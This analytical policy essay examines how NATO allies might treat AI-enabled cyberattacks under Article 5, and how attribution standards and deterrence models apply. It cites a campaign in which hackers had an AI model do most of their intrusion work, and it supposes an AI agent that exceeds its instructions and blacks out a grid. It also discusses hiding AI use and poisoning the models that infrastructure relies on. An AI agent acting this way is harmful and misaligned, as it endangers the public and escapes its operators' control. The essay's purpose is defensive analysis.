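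The NCSC's view may be shifting. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published in December, warns that the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. A week or so earlier, the agency's experts had stressed how little was new in the attacks. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one describes the attacks of recent months and the later one looks at what the models are becoming able to do.

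### The attacks under the harm test

The scale and effects test looks at what an attack did, so the known harm matters more here than AI's share of the work.

| Attack | Part played by AI | Evidence of AI use | Attacker named | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Anthropic's records of how the hackers used its model | Chinese state-sponsored group, by the company | A handful of intrusions; data stolen |
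| US industrial controllers, 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | Scripts described by five US agencies | No | No confirmed destruction |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | Artex, reportedly identified by CERT-EU | No | Personnel systems disrupted for more than ten days |
| Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026 | Unknown | "Speed and nature" of the attack | No | Online services down for days; payments continued |
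| Canada's export permit system, November 2026 | Unknown | Not explained | No | System offline for up to three days; any theft not disclosed |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems, 2026 | Unknown; probably sped up the intrusions | Artex, according to officials | Hackers linked to China, by unnamed officials | Seriousness unclear |

None of the six cases comes close to an armed attack. Anthropic's case was espionage, which the Tallinn experts did not count as an armed attack. The same applies to the American intrusions, unless investigators find that the hackers also damaged something. In an interview before his November summit with Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump treated Chinese hacking as routine, saying, "We spy on China; they spy on us."

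Delays to payroll and leave requests at the Commission are an inconvenience, and inconvenience alone is never enough under the Tallinn factors. The Canadian outage was shorter and mainly affected exporters. If the attackers copied details of arms sales, the loss could seriously harm Canada's security, but it would still be data theft.

The British case involved a more important service, because millions of people depend on the department's payments. The payments continued, but if they had stopped for several weeks, some people would have had trouble buying food or heating their homes. Governments that accept severe economic harm or lost function as grounds for self-defence would then have had reason to discuss whether the attack qualified. The link between the attack and the disruption that did occur is also less direct, because the department itself chose to take the online services down.

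The controller campaign had the greatest potential for harm but caused the least. The American position covers imminent threats, so a lawyer could ask whether preparations against waterworks and power stations qualify. Surveying controllers and testing scripts would not normally qualify. The agencies did not know who the attackers were, or whether they had decided to strike or were only keeping the option open.

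On present evidence, counting the attacks together would not change the result. Nobody has shown that the same attackers were behind the intrusions in Brussels, London, Ottawa and Washington. The attacks on the more than 200 targets listed by CrowdStrike could more plausibly be counted as one series, because the company attributes them to a single group. But CrowdStrike has not reported that the group damaged equipment or cut off an essential service, so there is little reported harm to add up.

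## Whether the use of AI should change the threshold

The use of AI did not change the legal assessment of the attacks of 2025 and 2026, because the known harm fell far short of an armed attack. It could matter in a closer case. Suppose one region loses power for a day in winter, four people die, and investigators discover that an AI agent ran almost the whole operation. Some ministers might want the alliance to treat the attack more seriously because of the agent's role, but under the main legal position, only the effects of an attack count.

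### The argument that only effects count

The view that AI should not change the threshold rests on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice considered whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Court noted that the UN Charter's provisions on force, including the right of self-defence, "do not refer to specific weapons" (para. 39). It added that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate "whatever the means of force employed" (para. 41). If the Charter contains no special rule for nuclear weapons, it is hard to find one for software. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but allied governments already judge cyberattacks by their effects.

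Keeping the threshold the same whether or not an attacker uses AI also has practical advantages. Two blackouts could be identical even if programmers spent a year writing the malware for one and an AI agent wrote the malware for the other overnight. If AI use lowered the threshold, the allies might owe collective defence to the second victim but not to the first. Attackers could reduce the risk of a collective response by hiring more programmers instead of using AI, and the victim's government would have a reason to exaggerate the part AI played. The allies are adopting AI for their own forces, so an adversary could apply the same rule to them.

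Dominika Kunertova (2026) concludes that AI does not by itself make an attack more escalatory. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, she expects governments to respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties.

Part of Kunertova's evidence comes from a closed workshop in Washington, where experts discussed a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. Most would have started with diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and then considered conventional strikes, cyber operations or directed-energy weapons. They agreed that a nuclear explosion designed to disable the drones' electronics would be unacceptable over NATO territory. The workshop is better evidence about nuclear escalation than about cyberattacks on power grids. Kunertova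 also describes no comparable attack without AI, so the workshop cannot show that the experts would have answered the same way if people had flown the drones.

Calling an attack "AI-enabled" may also overstate how much AI changed it. In *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Joyce Hakmeh (2026) writes that most attacks still exploit old, familiar weaknesses, as the NCSC also found. If an attacker enters through an unpatched firewall and shuts down a pump, the water company suffers the same loss whether or not an AI agent found the firewall.

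### The argument for AI-specific triggers

Under an AI-specific trigger, the allies would respond together to an attack carried out by AI agents at a lower level of harm than for other attacks, or before any harm occurred. A supporter of this trigger could begin with the same advisory opinion. In paragraph 36, the judges considered it imperative to take account of "the unique characteristics of nuclear weapons" when applying the law. In paragraph 43, they added that states should consider the risks of such weapons when judging proportionality.

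AI agents, like nuclear weapons, have unusual characteristics, but the comparison is only partly useful. The judges were concerned with the effects of nuclear weapons: their destructive power, the suffering they cause and the damage they do to future generations. That reasoning supports asking how AI changes the likely harm, but gives little support to treating the use of AI as an aggravating fact in itself.

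Speed is the best reason to treat AI-enabled attacks differently. A human team that breaks into a power company may need weeks to learn how its network operates, and the company has that long to notice. If an AI agent needs only an afternoon, a government that waits for a power cut before responding may lose its only chance to prevent the harm. Kunertova warns that such short timelines could paralyse the allies, and recommends that they agree in advance on what would trigger a response.

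AI agents can also attack many targets at once. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes a three-day NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that tested how allies handle simultaneous failures. Ukrainian specialists played the attackers and caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in a fictional country. They also spread AI-generated posts meant to destroy trust in its government. The NATO teams protected the infrastructure in two of the three scenarios, but a senior German officer said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". The exercise is good evidence that simultaneous crises strain governments, but weaker evidence for an AI-specific trigger, because people played the attackers and the only use of AI that FDD describes was to produce propaganda.

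An agent might also spread beyond its target, for example by following a supplier's connection from one country's grid into another's. The NotPetya malware spread across the world in 2017 without AI, so this danger is not new, but an agent could make it less predictable. An agent can search for new routes, whereas NotPetya could use only the methods built into it.

The effects test already covers much of what AI adds to an attack. If AI agents black out fifty towns on the same evening, or the attack spreads to a second country, the allies can count all of the harm. The test is less useful in the hours before the harm occurs, when the allies might still prevent it. The argument for an AI-specific trigger is therefore much stronger for early steps, such as consultation and shared warnings, than for armed force.

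The UN Charter supports the same conclusion. It limits the use of force, so the allies could lawfully agree to consult, exchange intelligence or expel diplomats sooner when an AI agent is involved.

Speed can also be a reason for restraint. Kunertova finds that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems make leaders more likely to misread an event and escalate by accident. A rule that pushed the allies to retaliate earlier would increase that risk, but requiring them to consult earlier might reduce it.

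### Whether people judge equal harm equally

Even if the legal test depends only on an attack's effects, governments and voters may care about the means. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, argue that people may come to see cyberattacks as a separate category from physical ones. A state that answers a cyberattack with missiles could then appear to be escalating, even if the missiles do the same damage.

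The American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public makes this distinction in a survey experiment published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2019. Each respondent read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States and then said which kinds of retaliation they would support. The attack had nine versions, all on a power plant, which Schneider (2018) describes in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. The researchers could therefore compare attacks that caused the same harm by different means.

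The two researchers reported some of the results in an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science website. They had recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The table shows how many supported air strikes after an attack that killed thousands of people.

| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
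| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

Respondents' support was 13 percentage points lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that caused the same harm. Kreps and Schneider suggest several possible reasons. Americans had never experienced a cyberattack that killed thousands, the attacker is harder to identify, and deaths from a failed power or water supply might come days later. An attack without bombs may also seem less frightening. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on support for retaliation, cites this finding but describes the reason as unclear, because other research had found that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses.

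The experiment did not test AI. It challenges the idea that the public looks only at an attack's effects, but it does not show that people would want a lower threshold for AI-enabled attacks, since respondents supported force less when the attackers used computers. An autonomous agent might frighten people more than human hackers do, or might make the attack look like an accident. The respondents were also judging an attack on their own country, and might have been more reluctant to fight for an ally.

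Other research suggests that people care about both the means and the harm. Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge possible military strikes that differed in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties influenced their judgments most, but the type of weapon still mattered when the other features were the same, and respondents preferred cyberattacks to every other type. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes research by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, who found that support for harsher retaliation rises with the perceived severity of a cyberattack, but found "no bright line" at which the public starts to demand it.

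Politico asked a simpler question in an online survey, which the polling company Public First ran in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom from 6 to 9 February 2026. *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (Miller, Nickel and Roussi, 2026) reports that a majority considered a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids an act of war. Canadians agreed most often, at 73 per cent. Fewer than half in each country thought the same about hacking and leaking political leaders' private conversations, and fewer still about spreading misinformation to influence an election.

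These answers roughly fit the effects test, because people judged the loss of hospitals or power more severely than the theft of information. But the published question did not say how long the shutdown lasted or how many people died. Someone who answered yes may have pictured a two-hour blackout, which almost no allied lawyer would call an armed attack, or a three-day blackout with dozens of deaths.

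People who call a cyberattack an act of war may also not want to go to war over it. In the earlier experiment, most Americans did not support air strikes even after a cyberattack had killed thousands. The Politico article mentions a cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service that contributed to a patient's death, and reports that governments have not officially called such attacks acts of war. A prime minister could cite the poll to justify a firm response, but the poll would be poor evidence that voters had accepted the consequences of military action.

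### Proving that AI was used

If a collective response depended on whether an attack used AI, allies would need evidence that it did. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, shows that thresholds can be based on the means of attack, as with the nuclear threshold and the taboo on chemical and biological weapons. She associates strong thresholds with agreed definitions, long precedent and overt actions, and says states must be able to verify an agreed threshold. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and states have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945. AI use in a cyberattack has no comparable precedent, is usually hidden and is hard to define.

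AI use is a matter of degree. AI probably wrote much of one script in the attack on Poland and did most of the tactical work in the campaign Anthropic disclosed, and other attacks may fall anywhere in between. The allies could set the threshold at a "substantial part" of the work, but they would then have to decide whether to measure that part by hours, number of commands or importance of the decisions.

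Whether an attack used AI would also be hard to prove. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked its model to do, but if attackers run a model on their own computers, no outside company has those records. Investigators may find traces of a known tool, as they reportedly did at the European Commission, or infer AI use from the speed of an attack, as the British government did. But attackers could remove the traces, slow their agents to a human pace, or plant signs of AI use to make a deliberate attack look like a malfunction.

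Sometimes it is unclear whether there was an attack at all. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an incident at a Florida water plant that the press reported as a major cyberattack but turned out to be an employee's mistake. If the allies also had to prove that AI was responsible, they would need more time and could get that wrong too.

Even firm proof that an attack used AI would not identify the attacker, because many groups share tools such as Artex. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, and stresses that answering one does not answer the others.

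Harm is easier to verify than the use of AI. Hospital staff know when they lost power, and engineers can show other allies a ruined transformer. Evidence of AI use is still worth sharing quickly, because it helps defenders predict what will happen next. If an AI agent is still active, another power company may have only hours to disconnect it. The allies can warn that company on a reasonable suspicion, without the proof they would need for sanctions or military action.

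### Four kinds of incident

NATO's statements on Article 5 do not mention AI, so applying them to AI agents requires some inference. Table entries marked "inference" go beyond allies' published positions and past practice, while the others apply existing rules or practice. "Armed-attack harm" means death, injury or damage grave enough to meet the scale and effects test. For allies that also count severe loss of function, the term includes that too.

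| Incident | When to consult | When to respond jointly without force | When to invoke Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI as a tool | An ally believes its security is under threat | A state has disrupted or tried to sabotage essential services | Armed-attack harm |
| An agent attacks on a state's orders | As above, or when operators find an active agent in the control networks of essential services (inference) | As above, or when a state has prepared sabotage through the agent (inference) | Armed-attack harm; some allies would include an imminent attack |
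| An agent exceeds its instructions | As soon as it threatens essential services, even if a state calls it an accident (inference) | The state hides the agent's role, or refuses to stop it or help repair the damage (inference) | Armed-attack harm for which a state is responsible; force only if more harm is likely (inference) |
| Someone attacks an AI system that infrastructure depends on | Signs of tampering with a system that several allies use (inference) | A state's tampering disrupts a service or forces operators to shut the system down (inference) | Armed-attack harm from the resulting failure, but not the loss of the AI system alone (inference) |

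When people use AI as a tool, the allies can treat the attack like any other cyberattack. Intelligence officers might ask a model to write code that opens circuit breakers, then test the code and launch the attack themselves. The model may have saved them months of work, but they chose the target and when to attack. After the sabotage in Poland, for example, the allies responded with joint statements and sanctions, and they would have had no reason to do more if AI had written all the malware.

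A lower threshold for attacks that use AI would weaken the existing rules. Hackers increasingly use AI for routine programming, so most serious attacks may soon involve it. If AI assistance were enough to lower the threshold, the allies would in practice have lowered it for nearly every cyberattack.

If a state orders an AI agent to cut off a region's power and lets it choose the method, the state has still chosen the harm, so the effects test works as well as it does for human hackers. The three-day January blackout that killed sixty people would be just as much an armed attack if an agent had opened the circuit breakers.

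Deciding how to respond is harder before an attack has caused a blackout. Suppose operators in three allied countries find the same AI agent in their control networks while the power is still on. Waiting for deaths before consulting would be reckless, and Article 4 does not require it. The three governments could share what they know and disconnect the affected systems the same day. If they could also prove that a state had sent the agent to prepare sabotage, the allies could respond together with sanctions or expulsions.

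Finding a state's AI agent in allied infrastructure would not be enough for Article 5, because the state might have put it there to spy, or to have the option of an attack that it never carries out. The allies would also need evidence that the state had decided to attack. The United States and the United Kingdom, which accept self-defence against an imminent armed attack, could argue that an agent able to act within minutes leaves no time to gather that evidence. But the agent's speed shows only how soon an attack could follow.

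A state might order an AI agent to copy documents from a grid company. While trying to keep its access, the agent exceeds its instructions and disables the controllers, causing the same three-day blackout. The state says it wanted only information and had lost control of the agent.

Kunertova advises NATO not to move its red lines when an adversary claims "accident" or "loss of control". The advice is sound, because any state could make that claim and the allies would struggle to disprove it. An accident can also kill as many people as a deliberate attack. Even if the state cites the Oil Platforms judgment to argue that it never aimed an attack at the victim, it did aim its AI agent at the victim's grid, and a blackout is a foreseeable result of sending an agent into a control network.

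The claim should matter more when the allies choose a response. If the state shuts the agent down, hands over its records and helps to restore power, military force would probably be unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The allies could still invoke Article 5 to organise help for the victim. If the state denies everything while the agent goes on to attack a second grid, the allies have a better case for stronger measures.

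Whether a state is legally responsible is a separate question. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that there is a structural gap in accountability, because rules for technology platforms exclude states and the law of war assumes human operators. If no state sent the AI agent, for example because a private company lost control of it, the incident might be a grave emergency but not an armed attack by anyone.

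Britain has begun to plan for such emergencies. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the risk of serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions was growing (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government is working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, on how to respond when agents cause serious harm. Officials would have to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. The government is also considering how organisations could report near misses.

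The British plans are still in development and concern the government's response at home, so they set no threshold for collective defence. But they show a sensible use for an AI-specific trigger. An agent's unexpected behaviour can justify investigating and containing it immediately, long before anyone knows whether another state is to blame.

Attackers may target the AI systems that infrastructure depends on without using AI themselves. For example, saboteurs might corrupt the data of a model that a grid operator uses to forecast demand and balance supply, until the model makes dangerous decisions and causes a blackout. A trigger based on the attacker's use of AI would not apply to this operation, but the effects test would cover the blackout.

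The loss of the model is harder to classify if the power stays on. Liivoja observes in the Lieber Institute article that AI systems have new weaknesses that attackers can exploit. He also shows that changes in technology can make rules uncertain even if the rules mention no technology, using the long dispute over whether destroying data is an "attack" in the law of armed conflict as an example. It could be just as uncertain how the rules apply to a damaged model. If engineers can switch to manual control and restore a clean copy, the harm is closer to a repairable outage than to a destroyed substation.

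Kunertova wants governments to designate data centres, cables, AI laboratories and commercial satellites as critical infrastructure. That would help allies decide what to protect, but it would not turn every intrusion into an armed attack. Copying a model's files from a data centre would be espionage, however valuable the model. The concern would be greater if several allies ran their grids with the same corrupted system, because one act of tampering could cut the power in all of them.

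Delay would weaken the case for force. Saboteurs might corrupt the data months before the model fails, so the harm would be less immediate and less direct than if malware had opened the circuit breakers. Kunertova also warns that foreign interference with a complex AI system can be hard to tell from an ordinary failure. By the time engineers had ruled out a fault of their own, the power might have been back for weeks, and sanctions would be much easier to justify than a military strike.

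## How certain an alliance must be about the attacker

The allies could send engineers and generators to a country with a blackout before anyone knew who had caused it. They would need attribution, a finding of who carried out the attack, before expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or using force. Investigators can rarely be certain, so the allies would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Whether a state is legally responsible for hackers it merely supports is a separate question.

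### How investigators build a case

Investigators usually begin with technical traces, such as the servers the attackers used, the code they left behind and the order in which they worked. These traces are easy to lose. In August 2026 CERT Polska published its reconstruction of the attack on the smaller of the two Polish heat and power plants. A laboratory could recover no data from the damaged controller the attackers had entered through, and staff had unintentionally erased more evidence when they reset the other controllers.

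The analysts first suspected that the damaged controller had been reachable from the internet, but found that it had not. They then learned that it held a SIM card for the grid company's private mobile network, which led them back to a router at the wind farm. The attackers had reset the router too, but its old software had kept a record of logins. With that record and the mobile operator's logs, CERT Polska could reconstruct the attackers' route, but the route did not show who they were.

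Internet addresses can mislead investigators. At another Polish energy site, the attackers tried to route traffic through a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET, a Slovak security company whose software blocked the data-wiping malware there, thinks the attackers had probably hacked the server. The Russian address was therefore weak evidence of a Russian attacker, although investigators had other reasons to suspect Russia.

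Intelligence agencies may have better evidence from intercepted orders, an informant, or access to the attackers' computers. But they are reluctant to share it, because an adversary who learns what the agencies know may work out how they learned it.

Motive helps investigators decide whom to suspect, but it can mislead them. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intruders in its computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, which had an obvious motive, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to introduce a mathematical model of how governments should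 respond when they may have the wrong suspect.

### What the law requires

No treaty specifies how certain a state must be about who attacked it before it uses force in self-defence. The UN Charter requires the state to report its action to the Security Council but sets no standard of proof.

In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the United States because it was the one claiming self-defence, so the judges did not have to establish who had fired the missile at the tanker. If the allies bombed a country after a blackout and could not later prove their case, a court could hold the bombing unlawful even if nobody ever found another culprit. But the judges did not set a general standard of proof that governments could apply to later attacks.

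Governments accept even less of a duty to explain their attributions publicly. According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, Australia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland are among those that deny any legal obligation to make or publicise attribution decisions. A government that may keep its finding secret can hardly be obliged to publish the evidence for it. It would still have to show a good deal of that evidence to the allies it was asking for troops.

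NATO leaves attribution, the naming of an attacker, to its members. Its *Brussels Summit Declaration* (2018) calls attribution "a sovereign national prerogative". In practice, one or more allies name the attacker, and the North Atlantic Council then decides how strongly to support them.

That support was strong after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In the same declaration, the leaders stood in solidarity with Britain in its assessment that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible and that there was "no plausible alternative explanation". British intelligence analysts now use "highly likely" for a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Many allies had already expelled Russian diplomats on the basis of that assessment, so they did not require certainty for a diplomatic response.

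The Council has been more reserved about cyberattacks. NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) recognised that the Czech government had blamed a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security for an attack on the Czech foreign ministry. Two months later, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) listed the allies that had each blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for other attacks. In July 2026 the Council condemned Russian cyber activities in its own name. But it only took "note" of the British and EU statements, which had blamed a particular Russian unit for the attack on Poland, according to the text that HSToday reprinted.

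This practice works well enough for condemnation, because an ally with doubts can accept a statement that reports another government's conclusion. It would work less well for a military response, where every government would have to be convinced of the attacker's identity. Since the Council needs unanimity, the ally that demanded the most proof would in effect set the standard for all 32.

### Who attacked Poland

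Within weeks of the attack on Poland's energy sites, capable investigators had linked it to two different Russian services. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska attributed it to Static Tundra, a group analysts connect to the FSB's Centre 16. ESET and Dragos had each named a different group with moderate confidence. ESET named Sandworm, which is commonly attributed to the GRU and caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

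CERT Polska based its attribution mainly on the attackers' infrastructure. They had worked through hijacked servers and routers, and these devices' communication patterns largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had already described as Static Tundra's. The group was also known to be interested in the energy sector and could attack industrial equipment. However, nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack before, which counted against the match.

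ESET based its attribution to Sandworm mainly on the malware. The wiper resembled one Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025. Both skipped certain folders, for example, and treated small and large files differently. The attackers had also spread it through Windows' central administration system, as Sandworm often does. ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. But it also noted that Sandworm had usually worked covertly in Poland or disguised its wipers as ransomware.

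CERT Polska made the same kind of comparison and found the similarities too general to determine whether Sandworm had taken part. The script that distributed the wiper used a technique familiar from Sandworm's attacks but shared no code with the group's known tools.

Both investigators might be right. ESET attributed only the wiping to Sandworm. It could not see how the attackers first got in, and suggested that another group might have gained access and handed it over, as ESET had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025. But this explanation does not fully fit CERT Polska's evidence, because the overlap with Static Tundra's infrastructure included both the break-in and the connections the attackers used to deploy the wiper. If there was a handover, the two groups must have shared servers as well as targets.

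In July 2026, the EU and Britain blamed a unit called Centre 16, in statements published by the EEAS and the UK government. Holyrood reports that Britain listed Static Tundra among the unit's other names, so the governments agreed with CERT Polska on the main point. Neither statement gave evidence or mentioned the case for Sandworm. Intelligence may have settled the matter by then, but outsiders cannot tell.

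The dispute would have mattered less for a collective response than for sanctions on particular officers, because the FSB and the GRU both belong to the Russian state. Suppose investigators had put the chance that the FSB was responsible at 55 per cent, the GRU at 35 per cent and anyone else at 10 per cent. They could not have named the service with much confidence, but they could have put Russia's responsibility at 90 per cent. If investigators had instead been divided between Russia and another country, the allies could not have responded against either with any confidence.

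### A worked example

Suppose investigators suspect that state A, state B or a criminal gang caused a blackout. Based on motive and past behaviour, they initially put the probability at 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for the gang. They then find malware and estimate the probability that each suspect would have used it if guilty as 0.6 for A, which has used similar code before, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for the gang.

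The investigators combine the two sets of numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. For each suspect, they multiply the starting probability by the likelihood of the evidence, which gives 0.30 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.01 for the criminals. They then divide each product by the total, 0.34. The probability that A is guilty rises to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88.

Now suppose they had found a publicly available AI tool instead of the malware. A and B would each have used it with a probability of 0.3, and the criminals with a probability of 0.4. The products are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.08, and A's probability falls slightly, to 0.47.

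| Suspect | Starting probability | Likelihood of the malware | Probability after the malware | Likelihood of the AI tool | Probability after the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| State B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Criminals | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Evidence helps identify an attacker only to the extent that some suspects were more likely than others to leave it. The malware is six times as likely to come from A as from B, but the AI tool is equally likely to come from either. Proof that A's hackers often use the tool would add nothing to the case against A if B's hackers use it just as often.

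The figure of 0.88 depends heavily on the investigators' assumptions. If they had started with a probability of only 0.2 for A and 0.4 for each of the others, the same malware would have raised A's probability to 0.67. If B had obtained A's code and might be using it to frame A, the probability of finding this malware in an attack by B could be 0.4 instead of 0.1, and A's probability would be 0.70. Investigators can also count the same evidence twice, for example by treating two security companies' reports as independent when both blame A because of the same server.

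Whether 0.88 is enough depends on how harmful it would be to retaliate against an innocent state, compared with holding back when A is guilty. Suppose the first mistake is four times as harmful as the second. If *p* is the probability that A is guilty, retaliating has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*), and holding back has an expected harm of *p*. Retaliation is the better choice when *p* is greater than 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The malware would be strong enough evidence to justify retaliation, but the AI tool alone would not.

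A stronger response should require more certainty about the attacker because it does more damage if the allies are wrong. They can invite expelled diplomats back and lift sanctions, but they cannot undo a missile strike, and an innocent state might strike back. The next table uses invented figures for harm to show how quickly the required certainty rises.

| Response | Cost of acting against an innocent state, if wrongly holding back costs 1 | Probability needed |
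|---|---|---|
| Expelling several diplomats | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sanctions on banks | 4 | 0.80 |
| Disabling government servers | 9 | 0.90 |
| Air strikes | 99 | 0.99 |

On these numbers, a probability of 0.88 would justify sanctions on A but not an operation against its servers. With a threshold of 0.8, as many as one in five responses could target an innocent state. A minister might accept that risk when freezing assets but would be unlikely to accept it when ordering air strikes.

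If the attackers were about to cut off another region's power and a strike could stop them, wrongly holding back might do ten times as much harm, which would lower the certainty required for air strikes from 0.99 to about 0.91. The allies would have to be honest about whether a strike would prevent the next blackout. They could also wait for more evidence, an option this simple calculation leaves out, but delay makes it harder to show that force is still necessary.

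### When better detection weakens deterrence

The calculation so far treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed, but in a model by Baliga and colleagues, it depends on how attackers expect the defender to respond. Chance gives at most one of several potential attackers an opportunity to strike, and that attacker weighs the gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of what happened and decides whom, if anyone, to punish.

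The defender gains *y*, which is less than 1, by punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. She therefore retaliates only if she thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is at least 1 − *y*. In the worked example, *y* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. She loses 0.8 by punishing an innocent state, four times the 0.2 she forgoes by sparing a guilty one.

Defenders can make three kinds of mistake. They may raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. They may fail to detect an attack, as Iran did for more than a year when it attributed Stuxnet's damage to causes such as faulty parts and incompetent engineers. Or they may blame the wrong attacker, as American investigators did in 1998.

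In the model, if attacker A attacks more often, the defender suspects A more after every incident and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. A state known for frequent attacks is also attractive to impersonate, because the defender already suspects it. American authorities say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An ally that assumes Russia is behind every power cut would give other states a similar opportunity to have their attacks blamed on Russia.

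Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues show this with a hypothetical example in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of attacks from either country. The attacks it detects produce one of two signals. Only Saudi attacks produce the first, so Iran can be certain who was responsible. When it detects the second, it is 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough for it to retaliate. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent.

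Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. It can no longer be sure that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating after those. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which pushes Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli below 75 per cent as well. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

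More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States retaliates against some attacks that appear to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but which appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so they become less willing to retaliate. North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

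In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks that she can attribute correctly. The allies therefore have a reason to pay for investigators and logs as well as sensors. If a system detected hundreds more intrusions but could not tell one attacker from another, the allies might be less willing to act on any of them.

In the model, milder responses also have a drawback. A defender who is unsure who attacked her will sensibly choose a response that does less harm if she is wrong, which supports requiring more certainty for more forceful responses. But attackers have less to fear if they expect sanctions where she would once have chosen something harsher. This drawback arises only if she was willing to use the harsher response in the first place. NATO's members have not used force after a cyberattack, so adding sanctions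 to their options is unlikely to have weakened a threat they would otherwise have carried out.

A defender who could commit to a response in advance would do better than one who decides after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent the damage. Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment sometimes includes a promise to retaliate less after attacks whose origin is particularly ambiguous.

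These examples show that the effects are possible, not that they are common. The model also has one defender, whereas NATO has 32 governments that require different levels of certainty, and it treats the harm from a mistaken strike as a fixed amount. The allies could not know that amount in advance if the state they wrongly struck had nuclear weapons.

### What AI takes away and what it adds

Investigators have long recognised hackers by their tools and habits, such as how they name files, a mistake they repeat or the hours they work. AI can remove many of these clues. An agent can work at any hour, and a model can write new code for each target in a style that can't be linked to anyone. Investigators have already faced this problem in Poland, where CERT Polska found that the wiper used against the manufacturer, which a language model had probably written, had no distinctive features and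 "cannot be used in attribution".

The loss is serious only if using AI removes the other evidence. If investigators in the worked example had found both A's malware and the public AI tool, and the two clues were independent, the probability that A was responsible would still be 0.87, so the tool would have done almost nothing to hide the attackers. Having an AI agent write new malware would hide them far better, because the probability would then be only 0.47.

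AI companies can supply a new kind of evidence, because customers who use a model over the internet leave records with its owner. These records may include the hackers' instructions, the times they worked, the addresses they connected from and how they paid. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* says Anthropic discovered the 2025 spying campaign because the hackers chose a proprietary model, which its owner controls and can monitor.

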